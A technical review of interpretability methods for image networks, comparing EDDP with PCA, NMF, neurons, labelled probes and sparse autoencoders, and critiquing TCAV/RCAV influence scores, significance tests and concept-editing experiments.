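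The coherence score, M, uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, instead of Broden's labels. For each detector, Doumanoglou's group cropped a rectangle around the detected area in the 100 images with the most confident detections, then computed the average distance between the crops' CLIP embeddings. Lower values mean that CLIP represents the crops as more similar.

M and precision sometimes move in opposite directions. On ResNet18, removing the requirement that directions be perpendicular raised precision sharply but made M slightly worse, from 6.44 to 6.57. M covers only each detector's most confident detections, and a detector for a varied concept such as "furniture" would score badly even if it were always right. The group used M and the labels as substitutes for human judgement and did not run a study with raters.

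### PCA, NMF and single neurons as alternatives

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the patch embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions need not correspond to concepts. In the four-patch example from earlier sections, the first component is (0.85, 0.53), which lies between the sky direction (1, 0) and the distractor direction (1, 1). Patch D, which has no sky, has a higher value along this component than the sky patch A.

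Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates each patch embedding as a weighted sum of learned directions. Neither the directions nor the weights can be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other. NMF can rebuild the four patches exactly from either the true directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), or the two neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neuron solution is trivial and always exists when there are as many directions as dimensions, so Doumanoglou and colleagues use single neurons instead of NMF in that case.

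NMF's directions describe how to rebuild a patch, so they are closer to encoding directions. Finding how much of each direction a new patch contains requires solving a small fitting problem instead of taking an inner product. NMF also needs non-negative features, which rules out EfficientNet because its activation function produces some negative values.

Single neurons are a strong baseline and take no computation to find. PCA rotates the feature space away from the neuron axes. On ResNet18, its 512 directions match only 63 distinct concepts, compared with 204 for the 512 neurons. This fits the earlier finding by Bau's group that random rotations destroy most of the interpretable directions.

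### Results on five networks

The table gives the results for seven detectors per eight dimensions. Each cell lists PCA, NMF, EDDP-U and EDDP-C in that order.

| Network | Precision | AP | S1 | S2 | M (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.25 / 0.67 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.16 / 0.43 / 0.53 / 0.49 | 18.1 / 31.8 / 47.5 / 46.3 | 5.6 / 18.2 / 32.1 / 31.3 | 7.48 / 6.96 / 6.64 / 6.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 / – / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.19 / – / 0.39 / 0.39 | 42.3 / – / 31.4 / 28.6 | 2.7 / – / 16.5 / 16.4 | 7.44 / – / 6.73 / 6.74 |
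| Inception-v3 | 0.28 / 0.60 / 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.17 / 0.32 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 59.2 / 72.9 / 210.4 / 174.0 | 4.1 / 15.9 / 25.8 / 24.7 | 7.39 / 7.29 / 6.77 / 6.92 |
| VGG16 | 0.28 / 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.31 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 25.8 / 24.8 / 34.7 / 30.9 | 3.1 / 9.9 / 10.3 / 9.3 | 7.86 / 7.44 / 6.93 / 6.93 |
| ResNet50 | 0.16 / 0.57 / 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.44 | 65.8 / 77.0 / 162.9 / 113.9 | 3.6 / 19.0 / 34.2 / 36.7 | 7.35 / 6.95 / 6.24 / 6.50 |

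EDDP does clearly better than NMF and PCA on ResNet18, Inception-v3 and ResNet50. It also covers more of the dataset with less overlap. On ResNet18, at least one EDDP-U detector fires on 86 percent of patches, with an average of 1.32 detectors per patch. The corresponding figures are 51 percent and 1.79 for NMF, and 75 percent and 8.89 for PCA.

The methods differ less in how many concepts they name than in their diversity scores. On ResNet18, 364 of EDDP-U's detectors pass the cut-off and match 222 distinct concepts, while 372 of NMF's pass and match 194. EDDP-U's much higher S2 therefore comes mostly from marking each concept more accurately. Its best detector for each concept averages an IoU of roughly 0.14, compared with 0.09 for NMF.

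The next table compares neurons with EDDP-U at equal numbers. Each cell gives the neurons' score first.

| Network | Precision | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 / 0.82 | 34.6 / 52.5 | 18.7 / 37.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.56 / 0.74 | 35.9 / 40.4 | 7.1 / 19.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 / 0.85 | 84.6 / 170.8 | 14.3 / 32.1 |
| VGG16 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 30.6 / 41.2 | 10.3 / 11.1 |
| ResNet50 | 0.47 / 0.72 | 90.4 / 209.2 | 16.6 / 33.0 |

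EDDP-U at least roughly doubles the diversity score on every network except VGG16.

PCA's higher S1 on EfficientNet is the clearest exception to EDDP's advantage, but it is less impressive than it looks because it comes from many weak detectors for the same few things. PCA's 1,120 detectors have an average IoU of 0.038, compared with 0.028 for EDDP-U's, so the typical detector in both sets fails the cut-off. Only 175 of PCA's detectors pass, and they share 34 names. Of those 175, 81 detect object parts and share just four names. PCA's S1 is still higher than the 37.5 that EDDP reached with its best setting on this network, a tighter cap on weight length.

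On VGG16, NMF matches EDDP in precision, AP and diversity, and it yields slightly more named concepts, 82 against 76 for EDDP-U and 67 for EDDP-C. EDDP-U has 333 detectors above the cut-off, but 237 of them share 13 object-part names. Its advantages on this network are higher S1, wider coverage and more coherent crops. An analyst who mainly wants a list of concepts would lose little by using NMF or the neurons.

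### Is the comparison fair?

EDDP learns a threshold for each detector, while the alternatives use a fixed quantile. Neurons and NMF detectors fire on about 0.5 percent of patches, whatever they detect. If sky covers 10 percent of patches, its detector can have a recall of at most 0.05. EDDP-U's detectors on ResNet18 fire on even fewer patches, 0.3 percent on average, but the share can vary between detectors.

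PCA's threshold is also unclear. The EDDP paper gives its quantile as 0.2, which would make about 102 of 512 detectors fire on each patch. But the reported redundancy on ResNet18 is about 10, which implies that each detector fires on roughly 2 percent of patches.

AP offers a partial check because it doesn't depend directly on the threshold. EDDP-U's AP is higher than NMF's on every network where both apply except VGG16, so thresholds alone don't explain its advantage. But the fixed threshold also affects which concept a direction is named after, and AP measures how well the direction detects that concept. A fairer test would choose every method's thresholds on the same labelled images before naming the directions.

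The NMF baseline is also at a disadvantage because Doumanoglou's group averaged each feature map down to a 2 by 2 grid before fitting NMF, to save computation. Each training vector therefore mixes everything in about a quarter of the picture, while the scores depend on individual patches. Fitting NMF to a random sample of full-resolution patches might give cleaner directions with a similar amount of computation.

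Published methods based on PCA and NMF usually analyse one class at a time. For example, they might factorise only the patches from images that the network classifies as "beach", which leaves far fewer concepts to separate. Some also rank directions by their effect on that class, or split a concept into finer ones by repeating the factorisation. Doumanoglou and colleagues applied plain PCA and NMF to all images at once and did not test these class-specific versions. Their results support using EDDP to survey a whole layer, but don't show that EDDP explains a single class better than the class-specific methods do.

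### How far behind labelled detectors?

Detectors trained with labels give an idea of how well linear detectors can do on the same features. Doumanoglou's group trained IBD detectors for the concepts that Network Dissection had assigned to EDDP-C's 512 detectors on ResNet18. They also tried two changes to EDDP-C after training. One merged all detectors with the same name, so that the merged detector fires if any of its members does. The other used labels to choose thresholds that maximise F1.

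| | Precision | Recall | F1 | AP | S1 | S2 | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 3.08 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 50.3 | 37.0 | 1.28 |
| EDDP-C, merged | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 30.8 | 30.8 | – |
| EDDP-C, labelled thresholds | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | – | – | – |

EDDP-C is almost as precise as IBD but finds only a third as much of each concept. Its thresholds are one reason, since lowering them using labels more than doubles recall and closes about half the gap in F1, although precision falls to 0.60. EDDP also splits concepts between detectors, so merging them raises recall to 0.35.

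The rest of the gap comes from the directions. AP doesn't depend on the threshold, and EDDP-C's AP is 0.47 while IBD's is 0.77, so even perfectly chosen thresholds wouldn't make EDDP-C's detectors as good. This is partly because IBD trains on the same kind of labels that determine the scores, whereas nothing in EDDP's training makes its boundary between, say, "car" and "van" match the annotators'.

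The redundancy figures also suggest that EDDP's sparsity objective is too strict. On average, about three IBD detectors fire on each patch, compared with 1.28 for EDDP-C. One would expect several to fire if a patch can show a car, a wheel and a street at once. IBD's false alarms explain some of the difference, but its precision is too high for them to explain most of it.

IBD and EDDP-C have similar S1 scores, but their detectors differ in quality. IBD reaches 54.7 with roughly 270 detectors, one per concept, while EDDP-C uses 512 to reach 50.3. Merging detectors lowers EDDP-C's S2 from 37.0 to 30.8, so the best single detector for a concept often outlines it better than the merged one and is a good first choice when clean outlines matter.

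### EDDP against UIBE and CBE

| Method | ResNet18, 512 detectors: S1 / S2 | ResNet50, 2,048 detectors: S1 / S2 |
|---|---|---|
| UIBE | 60.9 / 28.4 | 124.7 / 18.5 |
| CBE | 69.4 / 31.5 | 131.7 / 26.9 |
| EDDP-U | 52.5 / 37.8 | 209.2 / 33.0 |
| EDDP-C | 50.3 / 37.0 | 126.5 / 36.0 |

On ResNet18, EDDP-U's diversity is 20 percent higher than CBE's, but its total IoU is 24 percent lower. This fits the earlier ablation, in which free directions found more concepts but covered less of each one. CBE is still better for outlining large regions on this network.

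On ResNet50, EDDP-U improves on CBE in both scores. Its S1 is 59 percent higher, but the 1,909 detectors that pass the cut-off share 265 names, about seven detectors per name. The gain in diversity may not require free directions, since CBE with EDDP's shortest-path shift also reached an S2 of 33.0. EDDP-C has the highest diversity on this network, and its S1 is close to UIBE's.

### Sparse autoencoders

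Sparse autoencoders are probably the most widely used unlabelled method today. They learn directions by rebuilding each feature vector from a small number of them. In the basic version, the encoder's concept strengths v, called latents, and the decoder's reconstruction x̂ of a patch embedding x are

v = ReLU(W_encᵀ(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec v + b_dec.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |v_i|,

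averaged over patches. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most latents to zero.

In the four-patch example, suppose the encoder's columns are (1, −1) and (0, 1), the decoder's columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and all biases are zero. Patch B, at (4, 2), gives v = (2, 2), and the decoder returns 2(1, 0) + 2(1, 1) = (4, 2). Without the second latent, the decoder could only produce points of the form (v, 0), which are all at least 2 away from B. Ignoring strong distractors makes the reconstruction worse, so an autoencoder has to learn their directions too. EDDP instead relies on its filters to cancel the distractors.

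The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too small. If one latent has a decoder vector of length 1 and the true strength is a, the estimate v that minimises (a − v)² + λv is a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 2 is estimated as 1.8. Newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest latents.

The full correspondence with EDDP, including the swapped encoder and decoder, is as follows.

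| EDDP | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Decoding directions W | Encoder weights W_enc |
| Signal vectors Ŝ | Decoder weights W_dec |
| Constant vector c | Decoder bias b_dec |
| Threshold b_i | Encoder bias, with the opposite sign |
| Signal value above the threshold | Latent v_i |

Autoencoders and EDDP define sparsity differently. An autoencoder's penalty grows with the strength of a concept, while EDDP's sigmoid levels off near 1, so EDDP penalizes a strong concept hardly more than a moderate one. The autoencoder gets its encoding directions from reconstruction, while EDDP gets them from the covariance with the filter's output. EDDP also has an alignment loss, which the basic autoencoder lacks.

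Doumanoglou and colleagues did not compare EDDP with sparse autoencoders because autoencoders usually learn many more directions than the space has dimensions, and their own experiments never did. They leave the comparison to future work, but its absence is a serious gap. An autoencoder with 448 latents on ResNet18 would have been a simple baseline. They also left out vision transformers, although labelled linear detectors work reasonably well on them.

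### Autoencoder codes against probes on raw features

Autoencoders discard some information, so a classifier trained on their latents might do worse than a probe on the original features. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP. Their Concept Foundation Model is a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents that reconstructs each patch embedding from about 12 of them. Before training it, they smoothed CLIP's patch embeddings so that patches with similar content had similar embeddings.

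| Test | Original CLIP features | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Places365 accuracy, linear classifier | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| Segmentation, average IoU on eight benchmarks | 41.4% | 41.3% |

The losses are small or absent. The comparison between classifiers is imperfect because the one on the latents has many more inputs. The segmentation test avoids this problem because it trains no new classifier. It compares each patch's rebuilt embedding with CLIP's embeddings of class names such as "road", and the score is almost the same as with the smoothed original features.

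*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) helps explain why so little is lost. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues gradually coarsened the features of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, and applied probes fitted to the original features. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the coarse features explained less than about 80 percent of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 percent. But an autoencoder's errors may be less evenly spread than the errors from coarsening, so a rare concept could disappear even if reconstruction is good overall.

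These tests use all the latents together, so they don't show whether any single latent is a good concept detector. To assess individual latents, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed about 1,000 of them to five raters each. The raters judged more than half mostly or completely consistent. Comparing single latents with labelled probes for the same concepts, as in the comparison between EDDP and IBD, would be more informative.

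CLIP can also be used to name concepts without outlines, which avoids the gaps in Broden. Wittenmayer's group compared each latent's decoder vector with CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary and chose the closest word. This only works for features that share an embedding space with text. It also did poorly for specific concepts at first, so the group added in the decoder vectors of more general latents that fire on the same patches, which improved the names. For example, the vector for "turtle" can be added to the vector for a turtle's shell.

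More latents don't necessarily make the concepts clearer. When the group increased the number from about 4,000 to 16,000, Places365 accuracy rose from 55.5 to 56.0 percent, but a score for how consistently each latent marks the same kind of content fell from 0.488 to 0.418.

### One direction or several?

All the methods so far give each detector a single direction, which may be the wrong unit for a concept that varies continuously. Suppose a network represents a curve with orientation θ as (cos θ, sin θ). A detector with w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 fires only when θ is within 60 degrees of zero, which is a third of all orientations. Any single linear detector with a positive threshold covers less than half of them. If the network also adds a constant third coordinate whenever a curve is present, w = (0, 0, 1) detects every curve but gives no information about orientation.

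Fel and colleagues group an autoencoder's latents into blocks of b numbers and call the design block-sparse featurizers. For each patch, the model keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. A block's norm indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which variety of the concept it is. Setting b to 1 gives an autoencoder with ordinary single directions.

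They first tested the idea on synthetic features made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each shape, while single latents recovered about 53 percent. The test favours blocks by design, because a single direction can't represent a whole circle.

On DINOv3, the researchers measured how many bits it takes to describe a feature vector to a given accuracy. Some of these bits specify which units are active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 239. But larger blocks need more numbers to describe a position, so they save bits only if the features vary in groups. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and the best block size was usually between 2 and 4.

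The group also measured how many dimensions each block uses, using stable rank. This is the total squared size of a block's values divided by the part along its strongest direction. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if the variation is spread evenly over three. The average stable rank levelled off at about 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available.

In InceptionV1, an older convolutional classifier, individual neurons and autoencoder latents each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, but one block covered all the orientations. Its values traced a more complex path than a circle as orientation changed, with patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounting for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance.

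The best single block for an ImageNet class also had a higher F1 score than the best single latent at every sparsity level. With 64 active units, the maps were about five times smoother for b = 4 than for b = 1. Because k counts blocks, the b = 4 code has four times as many active numbers at the same k, which may account for some of these gains.

The evidence suggests that many concepts in DINOv3 span several dimensions, but an average of three dimensions per block isn't quite the same as three per concept. One block ranges smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, which could be one concept with internal variation or two similar concepts that training grouped together. The average may also differ in the last layer of a network like ResNet18.

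If convolutional networks represent concepts in a similar way, this could help explain why EDDP has low recall and many detectors with the same name, because several flat boundaries would each capture one part of a curved region. An analyst could test this by checking whether the signal vectors of detectors that share a name lie close to a common space of two or three dimensions, and whether the patches change gradually from one detector to the next.

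### Choosing a method

A labelled detector is the best choice for a concept the analyst can name and outline in a few hundred images. It had three times EDDP-C's recall at similar precision.

EDDP is more useful for finding out what a convolutional network represents without a list of concepts. EDDP-U is the safer default for naming and locating concepts. Single neurons are worth inspecting first because they need no training, and they did almost as well on VGG16. NMF on a single class's images is a reasonable start for explaining that class if the network's features are non-negative, although there is no direct comparison with EDDP for this task.

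Much more evidence supports sparse autoencoders than EDDP for vision transformers and for surveys that need thousands of concepts. Blocks are preferable when the concept varies by degree or angle, such as lighting or orientation. In tests with rendered objects under a moving sun, the length of one DINOv3 block tracked the amount of light on the object at every elevation, regardless of the object.

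These methods also work well in sequence. An analyst can use EDDP or an autoencoder to discover an unexpected concept, label a few hundred of the patches it marks and some that it misses, and train a linear probe on those labels. The probe should find many of the patches that the first method missed, and the analyst labels patches only for concepts that turned out to matter.

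## Testing whether a direction affects predictions and intervening on it

A linear probe can read a concept from the features even if no later layer uses it, so to test whether a direction affects predictions, the analyst has to move the features along it and check whether the output changes. The analyst can also use larger and more selective moves to answer "what if" questions about a photograph or to stop a network from relying on a shortcut.

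### TCAV's sensitivity score

Kim and colleagues measure how sensitive class k is to a concept on one image x with a directional derivative:

S_k(x) = ∇h_k(x)·v.

Here v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and h_k is the class score as a function of the layer's features. S_k(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the features start to move along v. The TCAV score is the share of class k images with a positive S_k(x). If a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score on 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

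Even a meaningless set of images gives a concept activation vector (CAV), so the group trains about 500 CAVs for each set, each against different random images, and uses a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The TCAV experiment used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with the class name printed at the bottom. Four networks were trained on versions with different shares of wrong captions. Their accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each relied on the picture. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers this depended on how reliable the captions had been. TCAV scores matched both patterns. When fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

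### RCAV takes a real step

A derivative describes only an infinitely small step. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, take a step of length a and measure the change in the class probability:

s_k(x) = f⁺_k(x + a·v) − f⁺_k(x),

where f⁺_k is the probability that the upper layers give class k. Their method, RCAV, scores a concept by the share of class k images on which s_k(x) is not negative, minus 0.5. A score of 0.5 means that the probability never fell, and −0.5 means that it always fell.

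To check the scores for single images, the group trained a network on lymph node slides after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones. They then changed the contrast of each test slide by 3 percent and recorded how much the prediction changed. In an early layer, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive of two slides 92 percent of the time and TCAV 45 percent, which is no better than guessing. In three deeper layers, RCAV scored 83 to 91 percent and TCAV 68 to 70 percent.

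RCAV also replaces the t-test with a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains a new vector on the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these vectors whose score is at least as far from zero as the real vector's score. Pfau's group compared tests on textures and the class "great white shark", which should be unrelated. Each cell gives the share of results that were significant before any correction for multiple testing.

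| Significance test | With RCAV's score | With TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The t-test fails because noise vectors also give scores well away from zero, and the test underestimates how widely those scores spread. The rates are rough because they come from 15 tests (three textures in five layers), and nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. But a test that finds an effect every time is no use as a filter, even if the network does use texture.

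### How influential are EDDP's directions?

Doumanoglou and colleagues ran RCAV with signal vectors instead of CAVs, because edits should follow the encoding direction. They added each vector to every position of the feature map with a step length of 5, rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1, and averaged their absolute values over all directions and classes. The table gives the result for seven directions per eight dimensions.

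| Network | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.95 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

PCA beats both versions of EDDP on every network except VGG16, even though its directions are by far the hardest to interpret. The group suggests that a direction for a single concept has a lower average because it affects only a few classes, whereas a direction that mixes several concepts affects many.

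That sounds plausible, but the score doesn't work that way. Every network here except VGG16 ends like ResNet18, so a step along s changes the score of class c by Δ_c = a(w_c·s) on every image. The new probability is

p′_c = p_c e^(Δ_c) / Σ_j p_j e^(Δ_j).

If a direction raises the score of one class and leaves the others unchanged, then on every image that class's probability rises and every other class's probability falls. All classes therefore get the maximum score of 1, so a direction this perfectly targeted would beat PCA.

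Low scores come from classes with a middling Δ_c. Take three classes, A, B and C, whose scores rise by 2, 1 and 0.

| Image | Probabilities of A, B, C | B after the step | B after a step five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

B loses the first image to A and gains the second from C, so its score over the two images is 0, although its probability changed by 19 and 9 percentage points. With the longer step, the network predicts A for both images and B's score is −1. PCA may therefore score higher on ResNet18 only because its directions push the class scores further apart. Comparing the spread of w_c·s between methods would show whether this is the case.

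Pfau and colleagues had already noticed that scores rise towards the maximum in later layers, and that any fixed direction reaches the maximum when the classifier is linear. The scores of 0.93 to 0.95 for EfficientNet and Inception-v3 are as expected near that maximum, and a gap of 0.01 between methods on these networks means very little. The VGG16 result, which favours EDDP, may be the most informative of the five because VGG16 has several nonlinear layers above its last feature map.

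The TCAV score's biggest weakness is that it measures how consistently a prediction moves, but not how far. Doumanoglou et al. mention this when they explain why some apparently irrelevant concepts show up as influential for a class. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a magnitude version of the score, which averages the sensitivity over images instead of counting how often it is positive. With a linear final layer, the analyst can simply read the effect on each class score from w_c·s.

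### The significance test has too few shuffles

For the significance test, Doumanoglou and colleagues label patches by each detector's decisions, shuffle those labels 100 times, and train a noise classifier and a noise signal vector on each shuffled set. They divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the product of the number of directions and the number of classes.

On ResNet18, 448 directions and 365 classes make 163,520 pairs, which gives a p-value threshold of about 0.0000003. With 100 noise vectors, the p-value can only be a multiple of 0.01, so a pair passes only if the real direction beats all 100. If the directions were no better than their noise vectors, about one pair in 101 would pass by chance, or roughly 1,600 in total. EDDP-U has 1,565 significant pairs and EDDP-C has 1,892.

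So the ResNet18 counts are close to what chance could produce. Ties also affect the counts, because a noise vector whose score equals the real one counts against significance. Ties are probably common on EfficientNet, where most scores are near the maximum and EDDP-U has only 243 significant pairs. The large differences between training losses in an earlier section could therefore partly reflect how often scores tie. Pfau's group warned that the number of shuffles has to grow with the number of tests, and here a threshold that low would need more than three million per detector. Testing fewer pairs, chosen in advance, would fix this with less computation.

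Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared signal vectors with pattern-CAVs, which use labels, for the same concept names on ResNet18. The pattern-CAV had a more consistent influence than every signal vector of the same name in 34 percent of concept-class pairs. This seems to suggest that the two methods are about equally good, because there are nearly two signal vectors per name, and a pattern-CAV exactly as good as each of two signal vectors would outperform both only a third of the time. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead interpret the result as favouring signal vectors because it is below 50 percent.

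### Do the paired directions match?

EDDP claims that the detector w reads the same thing that the signal vector ŝ writes. On real networks nobody knows the true encoding direction, so Doumanoglou's group devised a test that goes back to the pixels:

1. Pick 100 direction pairs at random from those whose detector passes the 0.04 IoU cut-off.
2. For each detector, take 10 images that contain its most confident detections.
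3. Change the pixels step by step to raise w·x at the positions where the detector found the concept. This technique is called Deep Dream, and after 40 steps a skyscraper detector fills the region with skyscraper-like patterns.
4. Record the patch embeddings at those positions every five steps and fit a straight line through them.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the line's direction and ŝ.

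About 90 percent of the cosines exceeded 0.7 on both ResNet18 and EfficientNet. The match was clearly worse when the group estimated the signal vectors from all patches instead of only those with the concept. The orthogonality loss made little difference to the share of cosines above 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than random vectors would give, but it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so half of the squared length of the movement can still be perpendicular to the signal vector. The same detector is also used to choose the images, mark the positions, drive the amplification and supply the values from which ŝ was estimated, so it is unclear how much the test can establish.

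Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A small gradient step that raises w·x moves the pixels along Jᵀw, which moves the features along JJᵀw. The signal vector is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the features among patches with the concept. A high cosine between JJᵀw and Σw means that the features move under pixel changes much as they vary between natural photographs.

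The procedure does not force the two matrices to agree. If features could move freely, they would move along w itself. The test therefore supports the signal vector as a description of how the network responds when there is more of *whatever the detector detects*.

Amplifying a filter and checking that the features move along the estimated direction can't show that the filter detects only one concept. In the four-patch example, the filter (1, 0) responded to both sky and brightness, and the covariance estimate was (1, 0.5) when the true sky direction was (1, 0). If pixel changes can alter sky and brightness equally easily, amplifying that filter moves the features along (2, 1), which is the same direction as the estimate, so the two agree even though both are wrong.

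Two controls would make the test stronger. The cosine between each line and the signal vectors of other concepts would reveal any general tendency for features to grow during amplification. The second control is the cosine between each line and w. Doumanoglou and colleagues report neither, but the match is poorer without subsampling, so the test does not always give high cosines.

### Concept contribution maps

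A detector's map shows where a concept is, and w_c·ŝ shows what the concept does to a class score. Multiplying the two gives a map of how much each concept in each patch contributed to one prediction. The derivation is simplest for a network that averages its patches before a linear layer, such as ResNet18. Its score for class c is

l_c = mean over p of (w_c·x_p) + constant.

EDDP measures contributions against a baseline. It computes the baseline by applying the full signal-path shift from the earlier section, which puts every detector on its boundary, and then applying the ReLU. The result is x⁰_p, and its class score is l⁰.

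Every patch embedding equals a point u_p on all the boundaries plus the concept content removed to get there, so x_p = Ŝv_p + u_p. The ReLU pushes the baseline slightly off the boundaries, so it needs the same treatment: x⁰_p = Ŝv⁰_p + u⁰_p. Subtracting one class score from the other cancels the constant and leaves

l_c − l⁰ = Σ_i (w_c·ŝ_i) · mean over p of (v_p,i − v⁰_p,i) + mean over p of w_c·(u_p − u⁰_p).

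The first part divides the score among concepts and patches. The last part is a residual that no concept explains.

There is one more complication. The amounts v_p,i come from solving for all concepts together, so the amount of "sky" depends on every other detector. The group wanted maps that agree with the detectors, so they use the plain reading r_p,i = w_i·x_p − b_i, which is positive exactly where detector i finds its concept. The value of the map at patch p is

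(w_c·ŝ_i)(r_p,i − r⁰_p,i).

r and v differ by a small correction term, which would be zero if every filter ignored all the other concepts and the distractors.

The correction can change the sign of a contribution. Suppose a sky filter also rises by 0.5 for each unit of sea, and a patch has readings of 0.4 for sky and 1 for sea. Solving for both together gives 1 unit of sea and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 units of sky. If w_c·ŝ is 2 for sky and the baseline is zero, the map shows a contribution of +0.8, the correction is −1.0 and the total is −0.2.

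### The baseball field

Doumanoglou and colleagues applied this to the ResNet18 baseball-field photograph from an earlier section, using 512 EDDP-C pairs. The residual is 0.28, so the concepts account for about 19.4 points, or 98.6 percent, of the 19.7-point difference between the photograph's class score and the baseline's.

The largest positive contributions come from "batter's box" and "baseball stadium", and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". Absence can count in favour of a class because the product is also positive when a concept that lowers the class score is weaker in the photograph than in the baseline. An ordinary segmentation map can't show the contribution of an absent concept.

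The small residual is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones, because any 512 independent filters, paired with any 512 independent directions that satisfy the same scaling, would divide up the score just as completely. With independent filters and directions, the residual should be exactly zero, because all patches and their baselines end up at the same point. A residual of 0.28 suggests that some of the 512 directions are nearly redundant.

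A more serious problem is that the correction flips the sign of some contributions. Of 17 concepts the group discusses, nine keep their sign, including "batter's box", "baseball stadium", "tree" and "forest road". The other eight change sign: a second "grass" detector, "sky", "wall", "pool table", "train", "highway", "outdoor volleyball court" and "airplane". The group notes that many of these eight contributions were close to zero before the correction, so a small error is enough to flip them.

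That doesn't fully resolve the problem for "train", which appears both on the list of flipped signs and among the strongest positive contributions. Unless these are two detectors with the same name, most of its contribution must come from the correction, and the colors of its map show the wrong sign. An analyst should print the correction next to each map and ignore any concept whose correction is larger than the map's total.

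### Overwriting a concept

To edit a patch, the analyst chooses a target value t for the detector's reading and moves the patch along the signal vector until it gets there:

x′_p = x_p + (t − w·x_p) ŝ.

Because w·ŝ = 1, the new reading w·x′_p equals t. In the four-patch example, the patch (2, 0.5) has a sky reading of 1.5. Setting t to 0 moves it to (0.5, 0.5), which removes all the sky and leaves the distractor's strength at 0.5. The target t can be the average reading of patches with or without the concept, or a very high or low value from the concept dataset.

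Doumanoglou's group tried two such edits on a photograph that ResNet18 classified as "driveway" with 69 percent confidence. Each edit removed one concept from the patches that contained it, then added another in its place.

| Edit | After removal | After addition |
|---|---|---|
| Road becomes building | driveway, 30.5% | outdoor apartment building, 22% |
| Building becomes airplane | driveway, 70.4% | runway, 57% |

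Both outcomes make sense, and the intermediate steps are informative too. The road clearly supported "driveway", while the house behind it hardly mattered.

The edits are very strong, though. Their targets were the lowest and highest 0.005 percent of readings in Broden's training images, a level that at most about 150 of the dataset's 3.1 million patches reach. Using the average reading of airplane patches would better test how the network responds to an ordinary airplane.

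We can also predict these results without running the network. Changing n of the 49 patches by an average of κ units moves the score of class c by (n/49)·κ·(w_c·ŝ), if no feature becomes negative. The runway example mainly shows that the "airplane" signal vector lines up well with the weights for "runway". Editing an earlier layer would be a harder test, because the effect would have to pass through several nonlinear steps. Two edits of one photograph are best seen as an illustration.

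### Repairing the chess network

The best evidence that an edit can be useful comes from the chess-piece network that relied on a "rook" stamp. RCAV gave the stamp's signal vector a score of 1 for "rook" and −1 for both "bishop" and "knight". The group could also check the direction independently because they knew which images carried the stamp. The pattern-CAV computed from those labels had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the signal vector, which EDDP had found without using the labels.

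The repair needs no retraining. It changes each patch embedding in the last convolutional layer to

x′_p = ReLU(x_p − m k ŝ), with m = σ(w·x_p − b).

The detector's output m is close to 1 where it finds the stamp and close to 0 elsewhere, so patches without the stamp barely change. The amount k is the difference between the patch's reading and the average reading of patches without the stamp. This is the overwriting formula with the change multiplied by m. It needs both w, which is used to detect the stamp, and ŝ, the direction along which the patch is changed.

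| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stamp | 93% | 92% |
| With the stamp | 34% | 65% |
| Both together | 64% | 78% |

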